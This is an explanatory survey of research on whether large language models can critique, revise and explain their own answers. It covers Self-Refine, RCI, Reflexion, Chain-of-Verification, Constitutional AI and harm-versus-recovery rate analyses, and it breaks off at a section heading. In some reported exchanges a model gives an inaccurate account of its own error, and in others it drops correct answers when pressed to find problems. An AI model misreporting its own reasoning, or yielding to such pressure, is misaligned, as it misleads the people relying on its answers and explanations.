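# Self-critique, self-feedback and self-explanation in large language models: how far they work and whether they are emergent

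## What it means for a language model to critique, correct and explain itself

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Developers train it on very large collections of writing, then train it further to follow instructions so that it can answer people's questions. A user can also ask it to look for mistakes in its own answer (self-critique), improve the answer using that criticism (self-feedback), or explain how it reached the answer (self-explanation).

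Much of the interest is practical. Human reviewers are costly and cannot respond instantly, as Pan, Saxon and colleagues note in *Automatically Correcting Large Language Models*, a survey of correction methods. A model can criticise and rewrite its answers at any time with some extra computation. Researchers have disagreed since at least 2023 about whether the rewritten answers are any better.

### How a model produces an answer

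A model's prompt is the text it receives before it starts writing, including the instructions, the question, any examples, and the conversation so far. The model then writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one and adds it to the text, and the model continues from there.

Greedy decoding always picks the most probable next token. Sampling draws a token at random, with more probable tokens drawn more often, and a setting called temperature controls how often it picks less probable ones. Temperature 0 is equivalent to greedy decoding. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) used temperature 0 to get a single answer to a problem and 0.7 to get a hundred varied ones.

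Because a language model's output is sampled at random, the same model can give different answers to the same prompt. Liang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Internal Consistency and Self-Feedback in Large Language Models*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4o five times how many full stops there were in a short string of punctuation marks. The string has five, but the answers were 4, 3, 3, 3 and 4. Changing the prompt can also change the answer, even at temperature 0, and asking for criticism changes the prompt. When an answer differs on the second pass, the cause may therefore be chance, the new wording, or a real problem identified in the criticism.

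Models do better on many problems if they first write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, obtained these steps by putting a few worked examples in the prompt. In their illustration, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. When the examples in the prompt gave only questions and answers, the model replied 27. When the examples included worked steps, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and gave the right answer. When the model was asked to give its reasoning after the answer, accuracy was about the same as with no reasoning, so the steps helped only when the answer could build on them.

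Developers have since trained models to do this. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many outputs, each output receives a score, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. A reasoning model is trained, usually in this way, to write a long chain of thought before it answers. That chain often includes reflection, meaning passages that re-examine what the model has already written. In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues wrote that models generating text token by token had no mechanism for correcting their own errors, and that a solution that went off course soon became unrecoverable. A reasoning model, however, can write partway through a solution that its last step was wrong, and then redo that step.

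### One problem, from first answer to revision

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) includes several complete exchanges with GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model of that period. In one, the model is asked how much Christina will spend on gift bags for a party. She has invited 16 friends and needs 0.75 bags per invited guest, because a quarter of them will not turn up. Each bag costs $2, so the correct answer is 16 × 0.75 × $2 = $24.

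The prompt asked for the reasoning along with the answer. In its reasoning, GPT-3.5 subtracted the absent quarter of the friends twice. It wrote that 4 of the 16 would stay away, leaving 12, and then multiplied 12 by 0.75 to get 9 bags, which cost $18.

The next prompt was "Review your previous answer and find problems with your answer." GPT-3.5's reply, the self-critique, reported a mistake and recalculated the result as 12 bags and $24. A third prompt instructed the model to improve its answer based on the problems it had found. The critique then became self-feedback, because it was part of the model's input during the revision. The final answer was $24.

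The self-explanation in this exchange is the set of steps that led to $18. The critique contains a second one, an account of what went wrong, which is mistaken. GPT-3.5 said its error was stating that Christina needs 0.75 bags per invited guest, but that figure comes from the question and is correct. It did not mention the actual error, the double deduction. The model therefore corrected its answer but misdescribed the error, and an experimenter who tested only one of these abilities would have learned little about the other.

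The same procedure can also turn a right answer into a wrong one. In another exchange, Terry eats two yogurts a day, four yogurts cost $5, and the question asks for the cost of 30 days of yogurt. GPT-3.5 first answered $75, which is right. Told to find problems, it multiplied the daily cost of $2.50 by the 15 packs Terry needs, instead of by the 30 days, and got $37.50. Experimenters measure the two outcomes separately, using the recovery rate for the share of initially wrong answers that revision makes right and the harm rate for the share of initially right answers that it makes wrong.

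The vocabulary varies from paper to paper. In their critical survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues divide the procedure into an initial response, feedback and refinement, and note that some methods skip the written feedback. Pan and colleagues compare the three roles to a patient, a doctor and a treatment, though one model may fill all three. Liang and colleagues use "self-feedback" more broadly, for any method in which a model evaluates and then updates its output or itself, even without written criticism. The Christina exchange fits the narrower sense, in which a written critique or a verdict goes back to the model for revision.

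### Where the feedback comes from

GPT-3.5 found Christina's missing bags without outside help, so the exchange is a case of intrinsic self-correction. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) defines this as revision without new external evidence. The second prompt may contain the question, the old answer and an instruction to look again, but it must not contain information about whether the answer was right.

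External feedback comes from outside the model. It might be the error message from running code, the results of a web search, the output of a proof checker, a comment from a person, or criticism from a different model. The source of the help matters a lot to a researcher, though not to a user who only wants a correct answer. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* that an improvement made with outside help does not show that a model can recognise its own mistakes.

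An oracle label is the known correct answer, taken from a benchmark's answer key. In several early experiments that Huang and colleagues re-examined, the experimenters compared each of the model's answers with the key and stopped the loop as soon as the two matched. Correct answers were therefore never revised, so accuracy could not fall. Even a program that guessed at random on a five-option multiple-choice test, and tried a different option whenever the key showed a mismatch, would score 100% after at most five tries per question. Kamoi and colleagues class such set-ups as unrealistic because someone who already has the answers does not need the model to produce them.

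The distinction between oracle feedback and ordinary external feedback is less clear in programming. If a task comes with tests that fully specify what the code should do, the model can run them to find out whether it has succeeded, and this information is also available in real use.

### The tests that recur

Most of the evidence comes from a handful of benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. The most common is GSM8K, Cobbe and colleagues' set of about 8,500 school-level word problems, which take two to eight steps of elementary arithmetic. Both the gift bag and yogurt problems come from it. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced a harder benchmark, MATH, with 12,500 problems from high-school competitions, graded from 1 to 5 for difficulty. A model is scored by whether its final answer matches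 exactly. The models of 2021 got between 3.0% and 6.9% right.

The other three test knowledge and reading.

- CommonsenseQA has 12,247 questions about everyday life with five options each, such as where on a river one can hold up a cup to catch water (a waterfall). Talmor, Herzig and colleagues (2018), in *CommonsenseQA*, had the question writers add wrong options that would look plausible, and people scored 89%.
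- BoolQ has 16,000 yes-or-no questions that people had typed into Google, each with a Wikipedia passage that settles it. Clark, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *BoolQ*, reported 90% for human annotators and 62% for always giving the commoner answer, which is yes.
- HotpotQA has about 113,000 questions, most of which require facts from two Wikipedia articles. One asks for the former band of a musician whom the question identifies only as a member of Mother Love Bone who died just before the release of the album "Apple". Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018), in *HotpotQA*, built it to test this kind of chaining.

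The answer format affects what a revision can do. BoolQ has only two possible answers, so any change either corrects an error or introduces one. On GSM8K, a model can also replace one wrong number with another. A benchmark's age matters too, because newer models may already answer most of its questions correctly. In Zhang's tests, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, a small reasoning model from Microsoft, answered 1,220 of the 1,319 GSM8K test problems correctly at the first attempt, so revision could correct at most 99 answers but could spoil 1,220.

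### Why not answer correctly the first time?

Huang and colleagues open their paper by asking why a model that can correct its own answer without new information did not give the correct answer to begin with. The model has the same knowledge both times.

One reply is that checking may be easier than producing. The standard example is satisfiability, the problem of finding true-or-false values for the variables in a logical formula that make the whole formula true. For a long formula, finding such values can take an enormous search, while checking proposed values only requires substituting them and evaluating the formula. Checking may also be easier because models write solutions in order. A model writing the second step cannot refer to the fifth, which does not exist yet, but a model critiquing the finished solution has all of it in its prompt.

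Cobbe and colleagues assumed that verification is generally simpler than generation. Kamoi and colleagues doubt that this holds when models check themselves, and after surveying the experiments they accept it only for tasks where verification is exceptionally easy. Their example is a request to name some politicians born in New York, where the model can check each name separately with a simple question. In the problem about Christina's party, however, the only evident way to check the answer of $18 is to work the problem again, and a model that misread the question once may misread it again. Experimenters therefore have to measure the generation-verification gap, the advantage of judging over producing, for a given model and task.

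Alternatively, a second pass may simply be another sample. Suppose a model answers a question correctly with probability *p* each time, and asking for a revision just draws a new, independent answer. The chance of a wrong answer followed by a right one is (1 − *p*)*p*, and the chance of the reverse is the same. If *p* is 0.7, 21% of attempts would look like successful self-correction, another 21% would go from right to wrong, as in the yogurt case, and accuracy would stay at 70%. Examples of repaired answers are therefore no evidence of self-correction until someone also counts the right answers that revision made wrong.

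Extra samples do become useful when there is a way to choose among them. Self-consistency is the simplest. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, had a model answer each question many times at a temperature above zero, discarded the reasoning, and kept the most frequent final answer. For *m* samples with final answers *a*₁ to *a*ₘ, the method returns

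$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}(a_i = a),$$

where the sum counts the samples that agree with *a*. With 40 samples per question, Google's PaLM-540B went from 56.5% on GSM8K to 74.4%, and no sample contained any criticism of another. The vote works because there are many ways to go wrong and wrong answers tend to scatter. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains, a model that is right only 30% of the time can still win the vote if no single wrong answer is as common. It fails when the model makes the same mistake repeatedly. GPT-4o's five counts of the full stops would have elected 3. The method also needs answers that can be compared, such as a number or an option, so it does not transfer directly to essays.

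In that experiment, Wang and colleagues also weighted each vote by the length-adjusted probability that the model assigned to the solution. This scored 74.1% on GSM8K, no better than a plain count, because the model assigned similar probabilities to its right and wrong solutions. The result is evidence against the idea that models can easily check their own work, though a written critique might still identify errors that these probabilities don't reveal.

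In practice, a second pass also differs somewhat from sampling a new answer, because the prompt contains the old answer and an instruction that may presuppose a fault, such as "find problems with your answer". Huang and colleagues suggest that these additions can lead a model to change an answer that was already its best.

The two replies lead to different predictions. If criticism finds real errors, revision should repair more answers than it spoils and beat a vote among the same number of samples. If revision is only resampling, the vote should do at least as well. A fair test therefore needs an equal-compute baseline, meaning a simpler method that uses the same number of model calls or tokens. One round of the procedure in the Christina exchange takes three calls, so the natural baseline is a vote among three independent answers.

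That comparison bears on the first of three questions about these behaviours, which is whether they improve the output. The second is whether a model's explanation accurately describes how it reached its answer, which can't be judged from whether the answer is correct. The third is whether the abilities are emergent. The word is disputed. It usually means absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, but some authors use it for abilities that appear without direct training.

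## How critique-and-revise loops work, and the first reports that they helped

Between late 2022 and late 2023, several research groups reported that language models could improve their own answers by criticising and rewriting them. The methods look similar, but some of the experiments relied on oracle labels, so their gains provide little evidence of what the model can do alone.

### The Self-Refine algorithm

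The plainest version of the loop comes from Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*. A single model writes the answer, the feedback and the revision, with no further training. Only the prompt changes. If *M* is the model, *x* the task and ‖ the joining of two texts, then

$$
\begin{aligned}
y_0 &= M(p_{\text{gen}} \,\|\, x)\\
fb_t &= M(p_{\text{fb}} \,\|\, x \,\|\, y_t)\\
y_{t+1} &= M(p_{\text{refine}} \,\|\, x \,\|\, y_0 \,\|\, fb_0 \,\|\, \dots \,\|\, y_t \,\|\, fb_t)
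\end{aligned}
$$

1. Generate. The first prompt usually contains a few example tasks with answers, followed by the new task. The model writes a first draft, *y*₀.
2. Give feedback. The examples in the second prompt show a task, an answer and a comment on that answer. The model comments on its latest draft.
3. Stop or continue. The program checks whether the feedback contains a stopping signal, such as a high enough score, or whether the loop has reached its limit, which is usually four rounds.
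4. Refine. The examples in the third prompt add an improved answer to each comment. The model now sees every earlier draft and comment, so that it can avoid repeating a mistake, and writes a new draft.

Madaan and colleagues wanted feedback to identify particular words or lines and propose a concrete change. In one example, a program used a loop to add up the numbers from 1 to *n*. The feedback was that the loop was slow and the formula *n*(*n* + 1)/2 was better, and the revised program used the formula.

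The stopping rule varies by task. When the model rewrites a review to reverse its sentiment, the loop continues until the review reaches the target sentiment. In dialogue, the model scores each reply on ten qualities, and after at most three rounds the program returns the revised reply with the highest total, because later drafts can be worse than earlier ones. In one run when writing acronyms, the model scored its four successive attempts for the same title 11, 17, 12 and 17 out of 25.

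### What Self-Refine improved

Madaan and colleagues tested the loop on seven tasks with OpenAI's text-davinci-003 (which they call GPT-3.5), ChatGPT and GPT-4. The GPT-4 results, in per cent, were as follows.

| Task | What the score measures | GPT-4 alone | With Self-Refine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue replies | Comparisons won, with a model as judge | 25.4 | 74.6 |
| Sentiment reversal | Comparisons won, with a model as judge | 3.8 | 36.2 |
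| Acronyms | Comparisons won, with a model as judge | 30.4 | 56.0 |
| Code readability | Variables with suitable names, according to GPT-4 | 27.4 | 56.2 |
| Constrained generation | Coverage of the required words | 15.0 | 45.0 |
| Code optimisation | Programs made faster | 27.3 | 36.0 |
| Mathematics (GSM8K) | Problems solved | 92.9 | 93.1 |

The two dialogue figures are the shares of comparisons won by the revised and the original responses, not separate scores from before and after revision. They add up to 100, so a judge choosing at random would have given each about 50. The reported gain of 49.2 points is the revised responses' margin over the originals. It makes little sense to average this margin with gains such as the 8.7 points in code optimisation, as the paper's headline figure of about 20 points does.

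The model that judged the dialogues was GPT-4 according to the main text, but text-davinci-003, one of the models under test, according to an appendix. The researchers also compared outputs themselves, without knowing which method had produced which. For GPT-4's replies in 100 dialogues, they preferred the revision in 54%, preferred the original in 16% and were undecided in 30%.

Some of the paper's other experiments suggest that the feedback itself contributed. In sentiment reversal, ChatGPT scored 43.2% with specific feedback, 31.2% with generic feedback and 0% when it revised without feedback. The effect was much smaller in code optimisation, where the scores under the same three conditions were 27.5%, 26.0% and 24.8%. Madaan and colleagues also compared each Self-Refine output with four ordinary samples from ChatGPT, and human judges still preferred the refined one. The comparison did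 not quite equalise compute, since a full run of four rounds takes nine model calls and the four samples take only four.

### Why mathematics barely moved

ChatGPT's feedback on the mathematics problems was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases. The model had solved about 75% of them, so even if it approved every correct solution, it must also have approved about three quarters of the wrong ones. It did this even though the example feedback prompt states that the solution contains an error and asks what it is.

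When the researchers used oracle labels to send only the wrong answers back for revision, GPT-3.5's score rose from 64.1% to 68.9%. It had gained nothing earlier. An appendix describes the ordinary mathematics loop as using correct labels too, so the flat results may also have had some outside help. The researchers also read 70 outputs from the mathematics and code optimisation tasks. Where revision failed, the feedback put the error in the wrong place in 33% of cases and suggested an unsuitable fix in 61%. The model mishandled good feedback in only 6%.

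A dialogue reply, by contrast, can improve without anyone finding an error in it, because many different replies are acceptable. The revised replies were generally more elaborate and engaging. The feedback step also rated replies on the same ten qualities that the judge later considered, so the loop revised replies towards the criteria used to evaluate them.

In sentiment reversal, the gain from Self-Refine depended heavily on the measure. The gain in the judge's preferences was large, but the judge's prompts favoured stronger sentiment and more exciting language, and the feedback repeatedly recommended stronger words. Madaan and colleagues also ran a standard sentiment classifier, which only checks whether a review is positive or negative, and found almost no gain. When the target was negative, GPT-3.5 succeeded 92% of the time alone and 93.6% with Self-Refine. When the target was positive,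 both scored 100%.

Subjective judging does not explain all the gains, however. GPT-4's coverage score tripled in constrained generation, where the model has to write a sentence containing 20 to 30 given words. A model can find a missing word by comparing the sentence with the list, but a misread arithmetic problem is harder to spot because the solution that follows from it may look consistent.

Newer models still have this difficulty. Wan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Output Critique*, ran one round of Self-Refine on five sets of puzzles and competition problems, all with checkable answers. Mean accuracy went from 30% to 25% for GPT-4o-mini and from 34% to 36% for GPT-4o. It also fell for two reasoning models, from 73% to 70% for OpenAI's o3-mini and from 69% to 61% for DeepSeek-R1. The researchers were proposing a rival method and chose problems on which earlier methods tend to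 fail, so these figures probably understate how well Self-Refine usually works.

### RCI and the effect of an answer key

Kim, Baldi and McAleer (2023), in *Language Models can Solve Computer Tasks*, called their method Recursive Criticism and Improvement (RCI). It uses the two instructions from the exchange about Christina's gift bags, which tell the model to find problems with its answer and then improve it. Unlike Self-Refine, RCI needs no worked examples of good feedback. In an implicit form of RCI, the model updates its output without writing a critique first.

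RCI raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 77.95% to 85.43% on GSM8K and from 64.56% to 68.11% on CommonsenseQA. But oracle labels decided when the loop ended, which protected answers that were already right. Kim and colleagues reported in an appendix that without the labels, the same two instructions lowered accuracy to 72.83% on GSM8K and 46.06% on CommonsenseQA. Accuracy fell on seven of the eight benchmarks, which they attributed to criticism of correct answers. Huang and colleagues later found similar losses in their own re-tests.

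RCI's main purpose was to operate web pages, for instance by clicking buttons and filling in forms. The model criticises and improves its plan, adapts each action to the code of the current page, and rewrites any action that the program cannot execute. The program checks only an action's format, so the model is not told whether the action was right. With a handful of demonstrations per task, RCI outperformed earlier systems that had learned from thousands.

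A written critique did not always help. *Exposing Limitations of Language Model Agents in Sequential-Task Compositions on the Web* (2023) compared different numbers of rounds, with and without a written critique. Success was lower with the critique in a task that required clicking a link (88–91%, compared with 95–99% without it), but higher in a task with checkboxes (94–100%, compared with 87–94%).

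### Reflexion: lessons for the next attempt

Self-Refine and RCI edit an existing answer, whereas in *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) the model starts again after a failure but keeps a written lesson from it. An evaluator scores each attempt. If the score is poor, the model writes a short account of what went wrong, and the program stores this lesson in a memory that holds the last one to three. The prompt for the next attempt includes these lessons.

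In one example from ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks, the model had to examine a mug with a desk lamp. It picked up the mug, lost track of the lamp and failed. In its reflection, the model wrote that the lamp was on desk 1 and that it should have gone there first. Its second attempt succeeded.

The evaluator differed from task to task, and so did the information that entered the loop:

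- On HotpotQA, it used oracle labels, and only failed questions got another attempt. When GPT-4 had the relevant articles in its prompt, accuracy on 100 questions rose from 68% to 80%.
- In ALFWorld, a simple rule called for reflection if the model kept repeating an action with the same result or took more than 30 actions. The game itself signalled when a task was complete. Over 12 trials, the model completed 130 of 134 tasks.
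- In programming, the model wrote up to six tests of its own and the computer ran them. No answer key entered the loop, but the test results were new information. GPT-4 rose from 80% to 91% on HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises.

The HotpotQA result has the same weakness as RCI's, but the written lessons seem to have helped once the model knew it had failed. Repeated attempts without reflection solved none of the questions that had failed the first time, and reflection added eight points over only keeping the previous attempt in the prompt.

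In programming, the loop's success depended on the quality of the tests. On MBPP, another set of Python exercises, accuracy fell from 80.1% to 77.1% with the loop. About 16% of the MBPP programs that passed the model's own tests were wrong, compared with 1.4% on HumanEval. Shinn and colleagues also tried the loop without tests on 50 hard Rust programming problems. GPT-4 solved 60% of these unaided and 68% with the full method, but only 52% when it reflected without tests, because it could not identify the programs that were already correct.

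Reflexion made no difference to StarChat-beta, a weaker model that solved 26% of HumanEval problems with or without it. Vicuna-13B, a small open model, also struggled with Self-Refine and often could not write feedback in the required format. Developers still use these designs with stronger models. For example, *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) describes a household assistant that stores at most three reflections.

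### Chain-of-Verification: separate checking questions

In Chain-of-Verification, the model writes factual questions about its draft instead of general criticism. As Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023) describe it in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, the model writes a draft, lists questions to check it, answers them, and then writes a final version. Their example is again a request for politicians born in New York, and the model's draft includes Hillary Clinton. When asked separately where Clinton was born, the model answers Chicago, and it leaves her out of the final list. The method uses no search engine or answer key, so it is intrinsic self-correction.

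The main design choice is what the model can see while it answers. In the joint version, the draft, questions and answers share one prompt, so the model may repeat an error from the draft. In the two-step version, it answers the questions without seeing the draft. The factored version also puts each question in its own prompt. In the last variant, the model also explicitly compares each answer with the draft.

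Only about 17% of the names in lists written by Meta's Llama 65B were correct, but the model answered about 70% of the individual checking questions correctly. This is one of the clearest early cases of a first answer being less accurate than the model was capable of. The share of correct names rose to 29% with the joint version and 36% with the two-step version. For biographies, the explicit comparison raised a standard measure of factual accuracy from 55.9 to 71.4.

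Part of the improvement came from leaving things out. The average number of wrong names per list fell from 2.95 to 0.68, but the number of right names also fell by about a third, from 0.59 to 0.38. Biographies became shorter too, going from 16.6 facts on average to 12.3. The method also does not protect against an error that the model makes both times. As *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out, a model that relies on its own knowledge may confirm a wrong answer.

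### Constitutional AI: revisions as training data

The earliest of these methods used the loop to train a model. In the Anthropic paper *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) began with a model they had trained to be helpful but not to avoid harm. They gave it prompts designed to provoke harmful replies. When one prompt asked for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, the model recommended an app. They then asked it how this reply was harmful, unethical or illegal, and it answered that hacking invades the neighbour's privacy. When they told it to rewrite the reply without the harmful content, it advised against hacking.

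The program repeated this four times for each of about 183,000 prompts, each time drawing one of 16 written principles at random to guide the critique and revision. Bai and colleagues then trained a model on the revised replies, together with helpful replies to ordinary requests, so that it would give replies like these on its first attempt. No person labelled any reply as harmful. The model had the principles to guide it, but received no outside information about whether a particular reply broke them.

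The researchers scored the revisions with models they had trained on human preferences. Harmlessness scores rose with each revision, while helpfulness scores fell. The critiques seem to have mattered mainly for smaller models. The largest model's critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, and it did about as well when asked to revise without writing a critique first.

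## When a second pass raises accuracy and when it lowers it

In the early experiments, the same instruction to look for problems raised some scores and lowered others. This is largely because revision can correct wrong answers but also make right ones wrong, so its effect on accuracy depends on how often it does each and on how many answers were right to begin with.

### Four outcomes and two rates

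Zhang tested Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, on the 1,319 test problems of GSM8K and counted how many answers stayed right, stayed wrong, became right or became wrong after a second pass.

| | Second answer right | Second answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First answer right | 186 | 44 |
| First answer wrong | 381 | 708 |

The model's first answer was right on 230 problems (17.4%) and its second on 567 (43.0%). The second pass corrected 381 of the 1,089 wrong first answers (35.0%) and changed 44 of the 230 right ones to wrong (19.1%).

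Let *a* be the initial accuracy, *r* the recovery rate and *h* the harm rate. A share 1 − *a* of the answers start out wrong, and revision repairs a fraction *r* of them, which adds (1 − *a*)*r* to accuracy. A share *a* start out right, and revision spoils a fraction *h* of them, which takes away *ah*. The change in accuracy is therefore

$$\Delta = (1-a)\,r - a\,h.$$

For Llama-3.1-8B, this gives 28.89 − 3.34 = 25.55 percentage points. Revision helps only if Δ is positive, which means that

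$$a < \frac{r}{r+h}.$$

The right-hand side is the break-even point. Here it is 0.350 / (0.350 + 0.191), or about 65%, and the model started far below it. If a model with the same two rates started at 95%, revision would add 1.75 points (0.05 × 35.0) and subtract 18.2 (0.95 × 19.1). Its accuracy would fall by about 16 points, to 79%.

This calculation gives equal weight to spoiling a correct answer and repairing a wrong one. In some uses, a new error may matter more than a correction. Zhang proposes giving harm a weight λ, though the experiments use only λ = 1. The break-even point then becomes *r*/(*r* + λ*h*), which for Llama-3.1-8B falls to 48% when λ = 2.

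The low starting score is probably due largely to the test setup. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba, started at 21.7% on GSM8K in Zhang's experiments but at 91.9% in *Confidence v.s. Critique* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). Some of the answers Llama corrected may therefore have changed only in format.

### Why a better model can lose accuracy

A model that starts at 95% would usually have different harm and recovery rates from one that starts at 17%. Yang and colleagues measured these rates for eleven models, using a second prompt that only asked the question again. They report a "confidence level", which is one minus the harm rate, and a "critique score", which is the recovery rate. The table shows five of their GSM8K results, in per cent, and the break-even points calculated from them.

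| Model | First accuracy | Harm rate | Recovery rate | Break-even point | Second accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-7B | 61.2 | 4.1 | 5.6 | 58 | 60.9 |
| Llama3-8B | 71.0 | 8.3 | 44.9 | 84 | 78.1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 81.3 | 4.4 | 33.8 | 88 | 84.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 93.6 | 3.2 | 23.9 | 88 | 92.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 95.7 | 0.1 | 7.5 | 99 | 95.9 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo have almost the same break-even point, the starting accuracy at which a second pass neither raises nor lowers the score. GPT-3.5 started below it and gained 2.7 points, while GPT-4 started above it and lost 1.5, even though GPT-4 changed a smaller share of its right answers to wrong ones. Qwen2.5-72B corrected few of its errors but changed almost none of its right answers to wrong ones, so it could still gain slightly from a very high starting accuracy.

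If revision is only resampling, the break-even point equals the model's initial accuracy, so accuracy stays the same on average.

### Repeating the revision

Members of the same group extended the calculation to several rounds. In Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, each round keeps a share 1 − *h* of the right answers and repairs a share *r* of the wrong ones. If Acc*ₜ* is the accuracy after round *t*, then

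$$Acc_t = (1-h)\,Acc_{t-1} + r\,(1-Acc_{t-1}).$$

Solving this gives

$$Acc_t = Upp - \alpha^t\,(Upp - Acc_0), \qquad Upp = \frac{r}{r+h}, \qquad \alpha = 1-h-r.$$

*Upp* is the accuracy that repeated rounds approach, from above or below, without crossing it. Each round multiplies the remaining distance to *Upp* by α. *Upp* equals the break-even point because accuracy stops changing when repairs and new errors balance. For Llama-3.1-8B, *Upp* is about 65% and α is 0.46, so the formula predicts accuracies of 43%, 55% and 60% after one, two and three rounds. A model with the same rates that started at 95% would fall to 79%, 71% and 68%.

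The formula assumes that both rates stay constant from round to round. To make this plausible, the researchers showed the model only its latest answer. Self-Refine does not meet this condition because its prompt includes every earlier draft and comment. Even with only the latest answer, the recovery rate might fall as the model fixes the easier errors and leaves the harder ones. But for Llama3-8B, both rates stayed nearly constant over the rounds tested.

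Yang and colleagues estimated the rates from a single round and compared the predicted curve with five actual rounds. The two matched closely across eight models and eight benchmarks, though not every combination was tested. They also set Llama3-8B's initial accuracy artificially to values from 0% to 100%, and its accuracy converged to the same level each time. When the second prompt was "Are you sure?", the ceiling on GSM8K was lower than the model's initial accuracy, and its score fell with each round.

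With an oracle label to stop the loop, *h* is zero and *Upp* is 100% for any recovery rate above zero.

*MarkovScale* (2026) also uses this model of repeated revision to work out when further rounds help, and *Correction and Corruption* (2026) cites an independent study by Liu and Meng that applied it to proprietary systems too. According to *Deep Self-Evolving Reasoning* (2025), most answers will eventually be right if each revision is more likely to fix a wrong answer than to spoil a right one. That condition only puts the final accuracy above 50%, which may still be lower than the model's initial accuracy.

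### Twenty-nine models on three benchmarks

Zhang compared first and second answers from 29 open-weight models, which anyone can download, on BoolQ, GSM8K and Corr2Cause. Corr2Cause is a set of 2,246 yes-or-no questions about whether a causal claim follows from statements about correlations. Always accepting the second answer lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause.

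Many of these losses were small. On BoolQ, 12 of the 20 were under one percentage point. But Devstral-2-123B's accuracy fell from 91.4% to 30.5%, which is worse than guessing. Zhang counted unreadable answers as wrong, which may have partly caused this.

The effect of a second pass depends heavily on a model's initial accuracy. Llama-3.1-70B corrected 35.0% of its errors on BoolQ, the same share as Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, but its accuracy fell 1.1 points because it started at 89.3%, above its break-even point of about 87%. On GSM8K, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B changed 44 right answers to wrong ones, as many as Llama-3.1-8B. But it had started with 1,049 right answers, compared with Llama's 230, so its harm rate was only 4.2% and its accuracy rose 6.5 points.

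The gains on Corr2Cause may not reflect better causal reasoning. Three models started at exactly 84.77%, probably because they answered "no" to every question. Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B may have risen from 56.1% to 83.7% just by more often answering "no", which is the more common correct answer.

Zhang could check the individual answers for only two of the 82 combinations of model and benchmark, both on GSM8K. In one, OLMo-3-7B's accuracy did not change. The program kept the old answer in all 1,301 cases where both answers were readable, including 432 where it did so by default because the model had not clearly chosen whether to keep or change it. In the other, Phi-4-reasoning-plus reached its token limit on 650 of its 1,319 first attempts, so the comparison does not measure how revision affects finished reasoning.

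The study also used different prompts and settings for different models, and it left out commercial frontier models and harder recent benchmarks. Its counts are good evidence that the effect of revision varies, but they do not show how often revision would harm the strongest models of late 2026.

### The wording of the second prompt

To isolate the effect of the instruction, Zhang kept the first BoolQ answers of 11 models fixed and varied only the second prompt. One prompt neutrally asked the model to double-check its answer, two urged it to keep the answer, and two urged it to switch. All five lowered average accuracy, the neutral one least. Strengthening the instruction to switch added more new errors than corrections.

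BoolQ's yes-or-no format makes such instructions risky. If a model switches 30% of its answers regardless of whether they are right, its harm and recovery rates are both 30%. The break-even point is then 50%, so any model with a higher initial accuracy will become less accurate.

Prompts that ask for criticism can also lower accuracy on GSM8K. When Yang and colleagues replaced their plain repeated question with a critical prompt, Llama3-8B's recovery rate rose from 44.9% to 47.9%, but its harm rate rose from 8.3% to 22.3%. The break-even point, the initial accuracy above which a second pass lowers accuracy, fell from 84% to 68%, and the model's initial accuracy was 71%. A prompt that encouraged confidence reduced both rates.

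Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues (2024) argued in *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* that asking a model to "find problems" suggests to it that its answer is wrong. In their example, the model correctly says that one would find a snake in tall grass in a field. When asked to find problems, it says that snakes also live elsewhere and changes its answer to a tropical forest. When given a neutral request to verify its answer, it keeps the original one.

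Across the paper's benchmarks, the "find problems" prompt lowered GPT-4's average accuracy from 89.1% to 80.5%, while the neutral prompt raised it to 89.7%. The neutral prompt raised the average for all four main models at temperature 0, which supports the paper's claim that intrinsic self-correction can help, but the gains were only about 0.6 to 1.1 points.

Even a neutrally worded request to double-check can lead models to abandon right answers. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (Hu and Qu, 2026) tested six small models on multiple-choice questions. When asked to double-check, the models spoiled 10.3% of their right answers and repaired 7.6% of their wrong ones. When six bland reminders, such as to review the question carefully, replaced the request, the models spoiled 19.7% and repaired only 9.6%. The researchers read each answer from the probabilities of the options, so the models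 could not work through the problem again. The result may not apply when they can.

### Revising only some answers

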